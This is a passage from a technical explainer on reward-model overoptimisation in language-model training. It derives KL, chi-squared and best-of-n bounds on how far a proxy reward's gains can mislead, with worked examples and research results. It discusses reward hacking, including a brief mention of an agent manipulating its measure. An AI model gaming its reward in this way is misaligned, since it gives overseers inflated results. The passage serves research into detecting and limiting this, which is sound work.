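This example differs from the Gaussian one in which responses have the errors, not in how large the errors are, since Gaussian errors can be any size. If r = r* + noise, the multiplier exp(r/λ) is the product of exp(r*/λ) and exp(noise/λ). When the noise is independent of r*, responses at every level of golden reward get the same average boost from exp(noise/λ), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels it. The golden gain is then exactly the same as from optimising r* at the same λ, as long as the average of exp(noise/λ) is finite. In the Gaussian example with λ = 1, optimising either r or r* gives a golden gain of 1, but optimising r uses 1 nat of KL divergence instead of 0.5.

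Gans derives a more general version of this factor, which depends on how the spurious feature varies with the golden reward. In his example, the spurious feature is highest on the worst response, so the factor favours low-quality responses, and it outweighs everything else once λ is small enough.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways optimising a measure can fail into four types. The Gaussian example is the type called regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable because any inexact measure differs from the goal.

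Gans's example fits their extremal type, in which selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the measure, fitted to ordinary cases, was only approximately right even there, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. The reward model in the example is closer to the first of these. Its weight on the spurious feature does little harm among ordinary responses, where the feature varies only between 0.2 and 0.3, but a lot where it jumps to 1.0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the distinction between the two types to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

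Plotting the average golden reward at each proxy score distinguishes the two types. In the Gaussian example, the plot is a straight line with a slope of one half. In Gans's example, it rises from 0.6 at a score of 0.48 to 0.9 at 0.62, then falls to 0.4 at 0.64. Best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalised policy both reweight responses by score alone, and stronger optimisation shifts their scores upward. The golden gain can therefore decrease only if the plot falls somewhere. Drawing the top end of the plot requires golden rewards for the highest-scoring responses, which ordinary samples rarely include.

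The other two types are causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal type with a reward model that relies on length, so selecting for high scores gives longer answers that are no better. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. In the adversarial type, an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating their results to models that could.

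### Correcting scores with Bayes' rule

Smith and Winkler propose treating the estimates as evidence about the true values. The decision-maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it on the estimates, and ranks the options by posterior mean, the average true value given everything observed. The posterior mean of the chosen option is not an overestimate on average, because the posterior mean is the correct expectation for every option given the data, and the choice depends only on the data, so it adds no information about the errors.

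In the Gaussian example, the posterior mean of the true reward is r/2. With the scores halved, the predicted gain from best-of-16 is 1.25, which matches the true gain. But halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-16 still selects the same response. The Bayesian correction therefore improves only the prediction when the noise is equal on all responses.

Using the posterior mean can change the choice when the noise is unequal. Suppose response A scores 2 with a noise variance of 1, and response B scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25. With the same prior as before, A's posterior mean is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and B's is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. A reward model is probably noisier on responses unlike its training data, and using the posterior mean would lower those scores most. Some training methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which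 is meant to have a similar effect.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the Gaussian model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites and scores them on a small set of questions. The best rewrite replaces the current instructions if it scores higher. The score on those questions is the proxy reward, and accuracy on 600 other questions stands in for the golden reward. With 16 questions, the winning rewrite's true advantage over the average rewrite was 1–51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The Gaussian formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064 over sets of 8 to 256 questions, and tended to overestimate it where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Multiplying the winners' measured advantages by an estimate of this ratio brought their average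 to within 0.6 percentage points of the true one. Without this correction, the average was off by 5.0 points.

Hu and Tang also show that equal noise does not change the ranking of proposed changes but can change whether to adopt any of them. If proposed changes do harm on average, a small measured gain is probably luck. Suppose that rewrites lower accuracy by 2 points on average, that their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 4. The posterior mean of a rewrite's true effect is then positive only if its measured gain exceeds 2 × 4²/2² = 8 points. This matters in practice, because only 4–39% of rewrites after the first round of their experiments were real improvements. Even so, decision rules based on posterior means did no better over whole runs than keeping every measured improvement. This may be partly because the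 theory behind those rules assumes new questions in each round, while the runs reused the same ones.

A posterior mean is only as accurate as the error model behind it. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat, by just using Bayes, but the same method can fail badly on an extremal error. Suppose a developer fits a straight line that predicts golden reward from proxy reward, using ordinary samples from Gans's reference policy. The line predicts 0.60 for the fair response and 0.88 for the good one, both close to the truth. It predicts 0.91 for the rare response, whose golden reward is 0.4. A developer who knew that scores of 0.64 go with bad responses would avoid them, but could not learn this from the line.

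### Low error on past data

The reward model in Gans's example does better on the usual tests than the one in the Gaussian example. Given two different responses from the reference policy, it ranks the better one higher 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the Gaussian model. Its scores also correlate more strongly with the golden reward (0.88 compared with 0.71). But best-of-19 with the model in Gans's example gives worse answers than no selection, while best-of-n with the Gaussian model improves answers at any n.

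*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen in a realistic setting outside language models. It examines the common practice of fitting a predictive model to past decisions, using it to find a better decision rule, and then using a predictive model again to estimate the improvement. Of 55 such papers published in *Management Science* over a decade, 53 estimated the benefit this way. Papers that defended the practice typically said that their models were accurate and well calibrated, that the past decisions were random, that the model family was rich enough to contain the truth, or that they had used separate data to choose the rule and to judge it.

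To test these defences, the researchers simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a way that no assignment rule could raise employment above its level under random assignment. The standard method still produced stable estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real programmes fail, and one of the teams behind those estimates has since established gains using a method without a predictive model.

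Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem because it removes only the errors that differ between the two halves. A model with the wrong functional form makes the same mistakes on both, even with unlimited data. Regularisation, which keeps a flexible model from fitting noise, also pulls its estimates towards zero wherever data are scarce. The resulting error is small on average over past decisions, but a new decision rule may choose those cases far more often.

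Suppose a developer in the Gaussian example checks the first reward model with a second one trained on fresh comparisons. Suppose also that half of the noise variance is an error both models share, such as a preference for confident answers, and the other half is independent between the two. Best-of-16 with the first model still has a proxy gain of 2.50 and a golden gain of 1.25. The covariance between the two models' scores is 1.5, and the variance of the first model's scores is 2, so the gain measured by the second model is 2.50 × 1.5/2, or 1.87. The check removes half of the overestimate. The other half comes from the shared error, and no amount of further data of the same kind would remove it.

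## Bounds based on distance from the reference policy

A developer who can't measure the golden reward can often still work out how far the optimised policy has moved from the reference policy. This distance, measured as KL divergence, limits how much the average of any reward can change, regardless of which responses became more likely. But the limit requires an assumption about how often the reward takes extreme values under the reference policy.

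### The square-root bound

A reward is sub-Gaussian if, roughly speaking, extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution. The exact condition, with a parameter σ², is that for every number t,

ln E_p[exp(t·(r − E_p[r]))] ≤ t²σ²/2.

A normal distribution with variance σ² satisfies this with equality. A reward that stays within a range of width w satisfies it with σ = w/2, so σ = 1 is enough for the proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 in the crashing-program example. Mroueh prefers a tail condition to a fixed range because a reward model usually ends in a linear layer, whose output has no upper limit.

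The bound follows from the KL-penalised objective in the first section. With λ = 1, the solution given there shows that for any function h of the response,

E_q[h] ≤ KL(q‖p) + ln E_p[exp(h)].

Some choice of h always gives equality, so one can also define the KL divergence as the largest value of E_q[h] − ln E_p[exp(h)]. Mathematicians call this the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. Now let h = t·(r − E_p[r]) for some positive t. The average of h under q is t times the gain in r, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term, so

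t · gain ≤ KL(q‖p) + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives a limit of KL/t + tσ²/2 on the gain. This is true for every positive t, so the best limit comes from the t that makes it smallest, which is √(2·KL)/σ. Substituting that value gives

gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL(q‖p)).

Doubling the largest possible gain therefore requires four times the KL divergence. The argument applies to each prompt separately, and to averages over prompts if the same σ works for all of them. Applying it to −r shows that the average reward can't fall by more than the same amount.

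The Gaussian example, in which the golden reward and the noise each have variance 1, reaches this limit. At λ = 1, the KL divergence is 1 nat, so the limit is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2, which equals the proxy gain. Mroueh notes that a better training algorithm can't exceed the limit. Only a reward with heavier tails under the reference policy could allow a larger gain. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between the normal and the exponential, the limit increases by a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

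Mroueh also derives bounds that use the tails of the reward under the optimised policy. These bounds show that the square-root limit is loose for some policies. Mroueh presents them as showing that no policy can reach the limit, but the Gaussian example does reach it. The bounds also concern a single reward, so they can't explain a gap between the learned reward and the true objective.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

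The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy has a simple formula. Suppose that each possible response has a tiny probability and that no two have the same score. Let the rank u of a response be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores lower. The rank of a single draw is then uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below v only if all n draws do, which happens with probability vⁿ. So best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

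The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier under best-of-n. That equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The square-root bound then limits the proxy gain in the Gaussian example to 2.71, and the actual proxy gain is 2.50.

The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. If every possible response had a fixed random score, best-of-16 would still move the policy by 1.84 nats. It would also beat a single draw 94% of the time according to those scores, because each of the 17 draws is equally likely to score highest and 16 of them belong to best-of-16. A high win rate under the reward model that chose the responses is therefore no evidence that the responses improved.

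Many papers used the formula as if it were exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n is, best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, which produces a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

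They instead prove that the formula is an upper bound. A response with substantial probability occupies an interval of ranks, say from a to b, where b − a is its probability under the reference policy. Best-of-n gives it probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so its multiplier is the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over that interval. Writing x for the multiplier, the KL divergence is the average of x·ln x under the reference policy. Because x·ln x is convex, its value at the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over an interval is at most the average of its values over that interval. Adding up the intervals gives a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh extends the proof to infinitely many responses and to tied scores, as long as selection doesn't favour one tied response over another.

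Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. At n = 16 with δ equal to one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is nearly exact when answers are long and varied. It is much less accurate when a prompt has a few likely answers. For "What is the capital of France?", it overstated the divergence of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model by about n = 20. In the crashing-program example, the true divergence for best-of-16 is 1.62 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for any n, because the reference policy gives the top-scoring response a probability of 0.1.

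The error overstates the KL divergence, so the square-root bound still holds but is looser. In plots of reward against KL divergence, the error makes best-of-n look slightly less efficient than it is.

### From proxy gain to golden gain under a KL penalty

The square-root bound applies to both the proxy and the golden reward, but using it for the golden reward requires knowing how r* varies under the reference policy. Mroueh (2024) assumes that the developer doesn't know this and tries to derive a limit on the golden gain from a limit on the proxy gain. The 2024 paper has separate results for KL-penalised training, where overestimation by the proxy reduces the golden gain, and for best-of-n, where the concern is approximation error. Mroueh later revised the paper with Apoorva Nitsure for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2025), and they still conclude that overestimation and approximation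 errors in the proxy reduce the golden gain.

For KL-penalised training, let q be the ideal policy for the proxy reward r, and q* the ideal policy for the golden reward r* with the same λ. As before, Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy, and Z* is the same average with r* in place of r. The proof has four steps.

1. No policy can score above λ·ln Z* on the golden objective. This includes q, so E_q[r*] − λ·KL(q‖p) ≤ λ·ln Z*.
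2. The policy q achieves the best possible score on the proxy objective, so E_q[r] − λ·KL(q‖p) = λ·ln Z.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the KL terms and leaves E_q[r*] ≤ E_q[r] − λ·ln(Z/Z*).
4. Since exp(r/λ) is exp((r − r*)/λ) times exp(r*/λ), the ratio Z/Z* equals the average of exp((r − r*)/λ) under q*.

Finally, subtract each reward's average under the reference policy. With e for the error r − r*, the result is

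golden gain ≤ proxy gain − λ·ln E_q*[exp((e − E_p[e])/λ)].

The last part, which we call the overestimation term, is a kind of average of the error relative to the average error on ordinary responses, with extra weight on large positive errors. Despite its name, it can be negative. In Gans's example at λ = 0.035, the golden gain is 0.119 and the proxy gain is 0.067, so the term must be −0.052 or lower.

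The inequality comes entirely from the first step, and it is possible to say exactly what that step throws away. By the same formula as before, the golden objective for q equals λ·ln Z* − λ·KL(q‖q*). Keeping the last term gives

golden gain = proxy gain − overestimation term − λ·KL(q‖q*).

In the crashing-program example at λ = 1, these numbers are 0.08 = 0.56 − 0.15 − 0.33. The inequality leaves out the 0.33 term, which is more than two-thirds of the proxy-golden gap. The bound becomes even looser with stronger optimisation.

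| λ | Proxy gain | Overestimation term | Upper bound on golden gain | Golden gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| 0.125 | 1.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 | −0.30 |

The upper bound is twice as high at λ = 0.125 as at λ = 1, although the policy at λ = 0.125 is worse than the one it started from. As λ approaches zero, the bound approaches 0.70, the golden gain from always giving the correct fix. In that limit, the theorem implies only that no policy can be better than the best response.

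The bound misses the damage because it averages the error under q*, the policy that a perfect reward model would have produced. That policy seldom gives the long wrong reply, so the large error on that reply barely affects the average. Mroueh describes the overestimation term as moving from the average error towards the largest error as λ shrinks, which would be true if q* did not also change with λ. Here the term approaches 0.8, while the largest error, measured relative to the average of 0.2, is 1.8.

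### The assumption behind the predicted downturn

To explain why the golden reward falls, Mroueh adds an assumption: for some fixed positive number δ, the overestimation term is at least δ·KL(q*‖p). Combining this with the square-root bound on the proxy gain gives

golden gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL(q‖p)) − δ·KL(q*‖p).

If the two divergences were equal, the right-hand side would rise to a peak at σ²/(2δ²) nats and then fall. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, it would peak at 2 nats and drop below zero after 8 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted curves of a similar shape to their reinforcement learning experiments, and Mroueh offers the inequality as an explanation of the decline in those curves.

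The decline, however, comes from assuming that a learned reward overestimates by an amount proportional to the KL divergence, which the proof does not establish. In the Gaussian example, the overestimation term is 1/(2λ), which grows without limit as λ shrinks. But KL(q*‖p) is 1/(2λ²) and grows faster, so no fixed δ works for every λ, and the golden gain never falls. Overestimation that grows only with the square root of the divergence makes the golden gain smaller at every level of optimisation, but never makes it decline with further optimisation.

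Even when the assumption is true, the bound may keep rising while the golden gain falls, because its two divergences are for different policies. The crashing-program example satisfies the assumption with δ = 0.5 at every λ in the table, but the right-hand side rises from 0.71 at λ = 1 to 1.54 at λ = 0.125, while the golden gain falls from 0.08 to −0.30. The reference policy gives the correct fix 30% of the time, so KL(q*‖p) can't exceed ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, and the amount subtracted is never more than about 0.6. A developer also couldn't measure KL(q*‖p), since computing q* requires the golden reward.

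### From proxy gain to golden gain under best-of-n

For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that the proxy and golden rewards differ by at most ε on every response. The proof uses another measure of distance, total variation (TV), which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn policy p into policy q. It equals half the sum of |q(y) − p(y)| over all responses y.

By the gap identity, the golden gain differs from the proxy gain by the sum of (q(y) − p(y))·e(y). Each error is at most ε in size, so the sum is at most ε times the sum of |q(y) − p(y)|, which is 2ε·TV. The golden gain therefore lies between

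proxy gain − 2ε·TV and proxy gain + 2ε·TV.

(Mroueh's comments on the result leave out the factor of 2, but the proposition and its proof include it.)

For best-of-n, TV follows from the multiplier n·uⁿ⁻¹. Responses gain probability if their multiplier is above 1, which happens when their rank is above u₀ = n^(−1/(n−1)). Best-of-n gives these responses a total probability of 1 − u₀ⁿ, compared with 1 − u₀ under the reference policy. The increase is

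TV = u₀ − u₀ⁿ = n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)).

Like the KL formula, this one is exact when every response has a tiny probability, and an upper bound otherwise. For n = 2, u₀ is 0.5 and TV is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the error changes the gain by at most 0.5ε. For n = 16, u₀ is 0.831 and TV is 0.831 − 0.052 = 0.779, so the change is at most 1.56ε. The maximum change never exceeds 2ε for any n.

Mroueh's proposition covers only the upper side, with the square-root bound in place of the proxy gain:

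golden gain ≤ √(2σ²·(ln n − (n − 1)/n)) + 2ε·TV.

Here a larger error raises the limit. At n = 16 with σ = 1, the limit is 1.92 for a perfect reward model and 2.69 for one with ε = 0.5. The second limit is higher because less is known about the golden gain, not because the less accurate model can be expected to do better. For the same reason, the possibility that approximation error reduces the gain appears only in the lower bound, where the proof subtracts 2ε·TV.

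For best-of-16 in the crashing-program example, the errors are 0, 0 and 2. Subtracting 1 from every proxy score changes the errors to −1, −1 and 1 without changing which response best-of-n picks, so ε = 1 is enough. The proxy gain is 1.31, so the golden gain must lie between −0.24 and 2.87. The upper end is useless because always giving the correct fix would gain only 0.70, but the lower end is fairly close to the true value of −0.12. If n grows without limit and we use the exact TV of 0.9, the lower end is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, which is exactly the golden gain from always giving the long wrong reply.

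Mroueh also points out that if the proxy reward's upper tail is at least as heavy as a normal distribution's, the proxy gain from best-of-n keeps growing roughly as √(ln n). The amount to subtract stays below 2ε, so if ε is finite, the golden gain must eventually grow too, and strong selection cannot leave the policy worse than it began. But real language models have a maximum response length and therefore finitely many possible responses, so their proxy gain does stop growing.

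The more serious problem is that ε covers every possible response, including strings no one would write. One such string with a greatly inflated score can make ε very large, even if best-of-n would need billions of draws to find it. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the Gaussian example has no finite ε and the proposition does not apply, even though best-of-n works well there at any n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, a paper that Beirami and Mroueh also co-wrote, run into similar problems with a softer version of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and R, they show that it moves the policy by at most

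ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R/λ))) nats.

For ordinary best-of-16 this bound is ln 16, or 2.77, which is looser than 1.84 but covers every λ. They then derive an upper limit on the golden gain by adding a term for the reward model's error to a term based on this distance. Stronger selection increases both terms. They argue that some intermediate λ is best because the distance term should be large and the error term small. But both terms raise the same upper limit, and a developer can't use such a limit to find the λ that gives the largest golden gain.

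Their regret bound limits how far the golden reward falls short of the best possible, so it can give a guarantee. For ordinary best-of-n, it multiplies the worst-case error by a sum of two terms. One term is large if the reference policy rarely produces the response that the proxy rates highest, and the other is large if it rarely produces the truly best one. For the crashing program, this part alone comes to about 10, so the guarantee is correct but uninformative, because the golden reward ranges only from 0 to 1.

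### Bounding the golden gain directly

A developer who knows something about the range or tails of r* can apply the square-root bound directly to the golden reward, without the proxy, using σ from the distribution of r*. In the Gaussian example, r* has σ = 1, so best-of-16 can't have a golden gain above √(2 × 1.84), or 1.92. The actual golden gain is 1.25, and selecting on r* itself would give 1.77.

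The range of r* is often known by definition. If the golden reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, its average is the model's accuracy. Every value is within 0.5 of one half, so by the argument used for ε, accuracy can't change by more than TV. Best-of-2 can raise accuracy by at most 25 percentage points, and best-of-16 by at most 78, regardless of which reward model is used.

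A perfect reward model can reach both limits, because it picks a correct answer whenever at least one draw is correct. If a model answers correctly 50% of the time, best-of-2 raises its accuracy to 75%. If it answers correctly 17% of the time, best-of-16 raises its accuracy to 95%. The limits also apply to losses. With a reward model that always ranked wrong answers above correct ones, best-of-16 could lower accuracy from 83% to 5%.

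The square-root bound also limits how much training can change the true reward. A reward between 0 and 1 has σ of at most 0.5, so a policy that has moved 0.1 nats from the reference policy can't have gained or lost more than 22 points of accuracy. A KL penalty therefore puts the same limit on the harm from a bad reward model and the benefit from a good one.

In a small experiment, Aminian and colleagues drew responses to adversarial safety prompts from OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, and chose among them with either a stronger or a weaker reward model. A language model judge stood in for the golden reward. For long and varied answers, a given n moves the policy almost equally far from the reference policy with either reward model, but they report that judged quality declined at large n only with the weaker one. Soft best-of-n reduced that decline.

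## Bounds based on average error, coverage and tails

The guarantees for best-of-n in the previous section depend on a reward model's worst error, but training targets only its average error on responses like those that annotators compared. Average error can also support a guarantee, but only if it is combined with a measure of distance that increases more than KL divergence does when a rare response becomes common.

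### The chi-squared bound

Optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by q/p. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of that multiplier from 1:

χ²(q‖p) = E_p[(q/p − 1)²] = E_q[q/p] − 1.

Suppose a policy always gives a response that has a 1% probability under the reference policy. The multiplier is 100 on that response and 0 elsewhere, so χ² is 99. The KL divergence is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

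Write e for the error r − r*. By the gap identity, the proxy-golden gap is the sum of (q(y) − p(y))·e(y) over all responses. Subtracting the average error E_p[e] from every e(y) leaves the sum unchanged, because the differences q(y) − p(y) add up to zero. The gap is therefore

E_p[(q/p − 1) · (e − E_p[e])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The first factor has a root-mean-square size of √χ², and the second has the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. So

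gap ≤ SD_p(e) · √χ²(q‖p).

A developer can estimate this standard deviation from golden rewards for ordinary responses, before optimising anything.

In Gans's example, where the rare response is the worst of three but scores highest, the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.10. A policy that always gives the rare response, which initially had a probability of 2%, has χ² = 49. The average error can therefore grow by at most 0.10 × √49 = 0.70, and it actually grows by 0.43.

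For best-of-n, the multiplier on a response of rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its average square is n²/(2n − 1), which gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

Like the KL formula, this formula is exact when every response has a tiny probability and is an upper bound otherwise. At n = 16 it gives 225/31, or about 7.26. For large n it is roughly n/2.

### A lower bound on the golden gain

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to guarantee a minimum golden gain. They start from how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. Optimising average speed then leads the simulated cars to block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and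 the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, under the reference policy. They prove that

golden gain / SD(r*) ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain / SD(r) − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

This is the chi-squared bound applied after rescaling r so that, on ordinary responses, it rises by one point on average for each point of r*. The difference between the rescaled r and r* is then an error uncorrelated with r*, and the bound limits how much that error can grow. Without the rescaling, a proxy of exactly 2r* would seem to have a large error.

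In the Gaussian example, the golden reward and the noise each have variance 1, so ρ is 0.71 and the noise is the error, with no rescaling needed. The golden gain is at least the proxy gain minus √χ².

| n | Proxy gain | Limit on the gap (√χ²) | Guaranteed golden gain | Actual golden gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.81 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
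| 16 | 2.50 | 2.69 | −0.20 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 7.02 | −3.47 | 1.77 |

The guarantee peaks at n = 4 and is slightly negative at n = 16, where the true golden gain is 1.25 standard deviations. The proxy gain grows roughly as √(ln n) while √χ² grows roughly as √n, so the guarantee always becomes negative eventually, though at a larger n if the reward model is better. With a correlation of 0.9, best-of-16 has a guaranteed gain of 0.66 and an actual gain of 1.59.

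A better proof would hardly improve the bound at n = 16. A different golden reward could rise with the proxy score over about the lowest four-fifths of responses, then fall, ending below average in the top 5%, and still have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.71 with the proxy. Best-of-16 would then lower the mean golden reward by 0.19. The correlation, the proxy gain and χ² are the same as in the Gaussian example, so those three numbers alone cannot guarantee a gain.

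Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guarantee, in standard deviations of the true reward, never exceeds (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². That factor is 0.41 for a correlation of 0.71 but only 0.05 for a correlation of 0.1, so a weakly correlated proxy can guarantee very little, despite the 1/ρ at the front of the formula. For any ρ between 0 and 1, they also construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee isn't positive for any policy. A developer who finds a positive value therefore knows that the true reward has risen, but if the value is negative, the true reward may or may not have risen.

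The theorem also covers agents that act over many steps. For these agents, χ² has to compare the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the policies' choices within each situation isn't enough, because small differences can accumulate. In a simulated insulin controller, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the original at each step produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

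### Coverage, and why a larger n can hurt

The chi-squared bound concerns a policy that a developer already has. One can also ask how good a policy any method could find with a given reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this for methods that sample responses from the reference policy and score them. They measure regret, the golden reward of some better policy minus the golden reward that the method achieves. Two quantities determine the answer. One is s, the root-mean-square error of the reward model under the reference policy. The other is coverage, which they measure for a better policy q′ by

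C = E_q′[q′/p] = 1 + χ²(q′‖p).

A large C means poor coverage. In the crashing-program example, the policy that always gives the correct fix has C = 1/0.3, or 3.3.

To see why coverage matters, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, s is 0.02, and the better policy uses only responses that make up 4% of the reference policy's output, so C is 25. The reward model could underrate all of those responses by 0.1, because that adds only 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.02² to the mean squared error. If they are actually 0.1 better than the rest, the scores then show no difference, and no method can tell which responses to choose. In general, errors like this can hide an advantage of √C·s. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, however much computation it uses, and any C of at least 16 (within the range that the reference policy allows), there is a case with a regret of at least √C·s/4, which is 0.025 here.

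For best-of-n, they derive an upper bound on regret with two parts. The first shrinks with n. It is proportional to C/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and reflects the chance that none of the n draws is as good as the better policy's responses. The second is √n·s, which grows with n. The response that best-of-n keeps is one of the n draws, so its squared error is at most the sum of all n squared errors, which averages n·s². Its typical error is therefore at most √n·s.

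A single rare response can bring the error close to that limit. Suppose s = 0.02 and the reward model is exact except on one response, which has a probability of 1% and is overrated by 0.2. If this overrating is just enough to give the response the highest score, best-of-10 returns it about 10% of the time and best-of-100 about 63% of the time. Best-of-100 then loses about 0.13 on average compared with the other responses. At the same average error, a response with a probability of 0.25% could be overrated by 0.4, and best-of-400 would lose about 0.25.

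The best choice of n balances the two parts and gives an upper bound on regret proportional to s^(2/3), apart from logarithms. The lower bound for any method is proportional to s. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth therefore cuts best-of-n's upper bound only to a quarter. Huang and colleagues show that this weakness is in best-of-n itself, because for every n there is a case where its regret is about as large as the upper bound.

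Best-of-n does better under stricter coverage, where the multiplier q′/p of the better policy has a known maximum. If n is a little larger than that maximum, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit. Answers that are simply right or wrong fit this condition well, because the best policy can raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which makes the average and maximum multipliers equal.

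These are worst cases, and the bad response in them changes with n. In the Gaussian example, best-of-n keeps improving the golden reward as n grows, even though the average error is far larger than 0.02. When the average error is low, harm at a large n is possible but not certain.

### Pessimism

Pessimism, in this literature, means judging a policy by a cautious estimate of its true reward, one that is lower where the reward model has had less data to learn from. Huang and colleagues do this by subtracting a chi-squared penalty. They choose the policy q that maximises

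E_q[r] − (κ/2)·E_q[q/p],

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the multiplier

q/p = max(0, (r − m)/κ),

with the number m chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score above m, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Write C_q for E_q[q/p]. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the average size of the error under any policy q is at most s·√C_q. A product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so

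s·√C_q ≤ (κ/2)·C_q + s²/(2κ).

The first term on the right is exactly the penalty. The penalised proxy reward of any policy is therefore at most s²/(2κ) above its golden reward. The chosen policy has the highest penalised proxy reward, so it does at least as well on that measure as the better policy q′. And the penalised proxy reward of q′ falls short of its golden reward by at most s·√C + (κ/2)·C. Putting these together,

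regret ≤ s·√C + (κ/2)·C + s²/(2κ).

With κ = s/√C, the right-hand side is 2s·√C. For s = 0.02 and C = 25 that is 0.20, eight times the lower limit for any method. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The same inequality limits how far the policy can fall below its starting point. If q′ is the reference policy itself, then C = 1, and with the same κ of 0.004, the golden reward can drop by at most 0.072.

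To apply the rule without training, one draws n responses and finds the m that makes their average multiplier equal to 1. One then accepts each response with probability proportional to its multiplier and returns the first one accepted. If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest multiplier is about R/κ, so somewhat more than R/κ draws are enough. Sampling from a KL-penalised policy this way could take exp(R/λ) draws. Once n is large enough, the guarantee no longer depends on n, because κ limits the optimisation and n only affects how accurately the sampling follows the intended policy. Choosing the ideal κ requires knowing s and C, which a developer usually doesn't.

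In Gans's example, the chi-squared penalty leaves a lot of room for error in κ. The best chi-squared-penalised policy, at κ = 0.072, has a golden reward of 0.878, only slightly higher than the 0.862 of the best KL-penalised policy. But a KL penalty about four times weaker than the best one makes the policy worse than the reference policy, whereas the chi-squared penalty has to be about 50 times too weak. The reward model prefers the rare response to the good one by only 0.02, and as the penalty weakens, the KL penalty's exponential multiplier turns that small difference into a large one much sooner.

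Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on grade-school maths problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers reported results for its best κ but kept n fixed for best-of-n. Many of the differences across their tasks were still within statistical error. They attribute this to the tasks having right and wrong answers, since their theory predicts that best-of-n is already close to optimal on such tasks.

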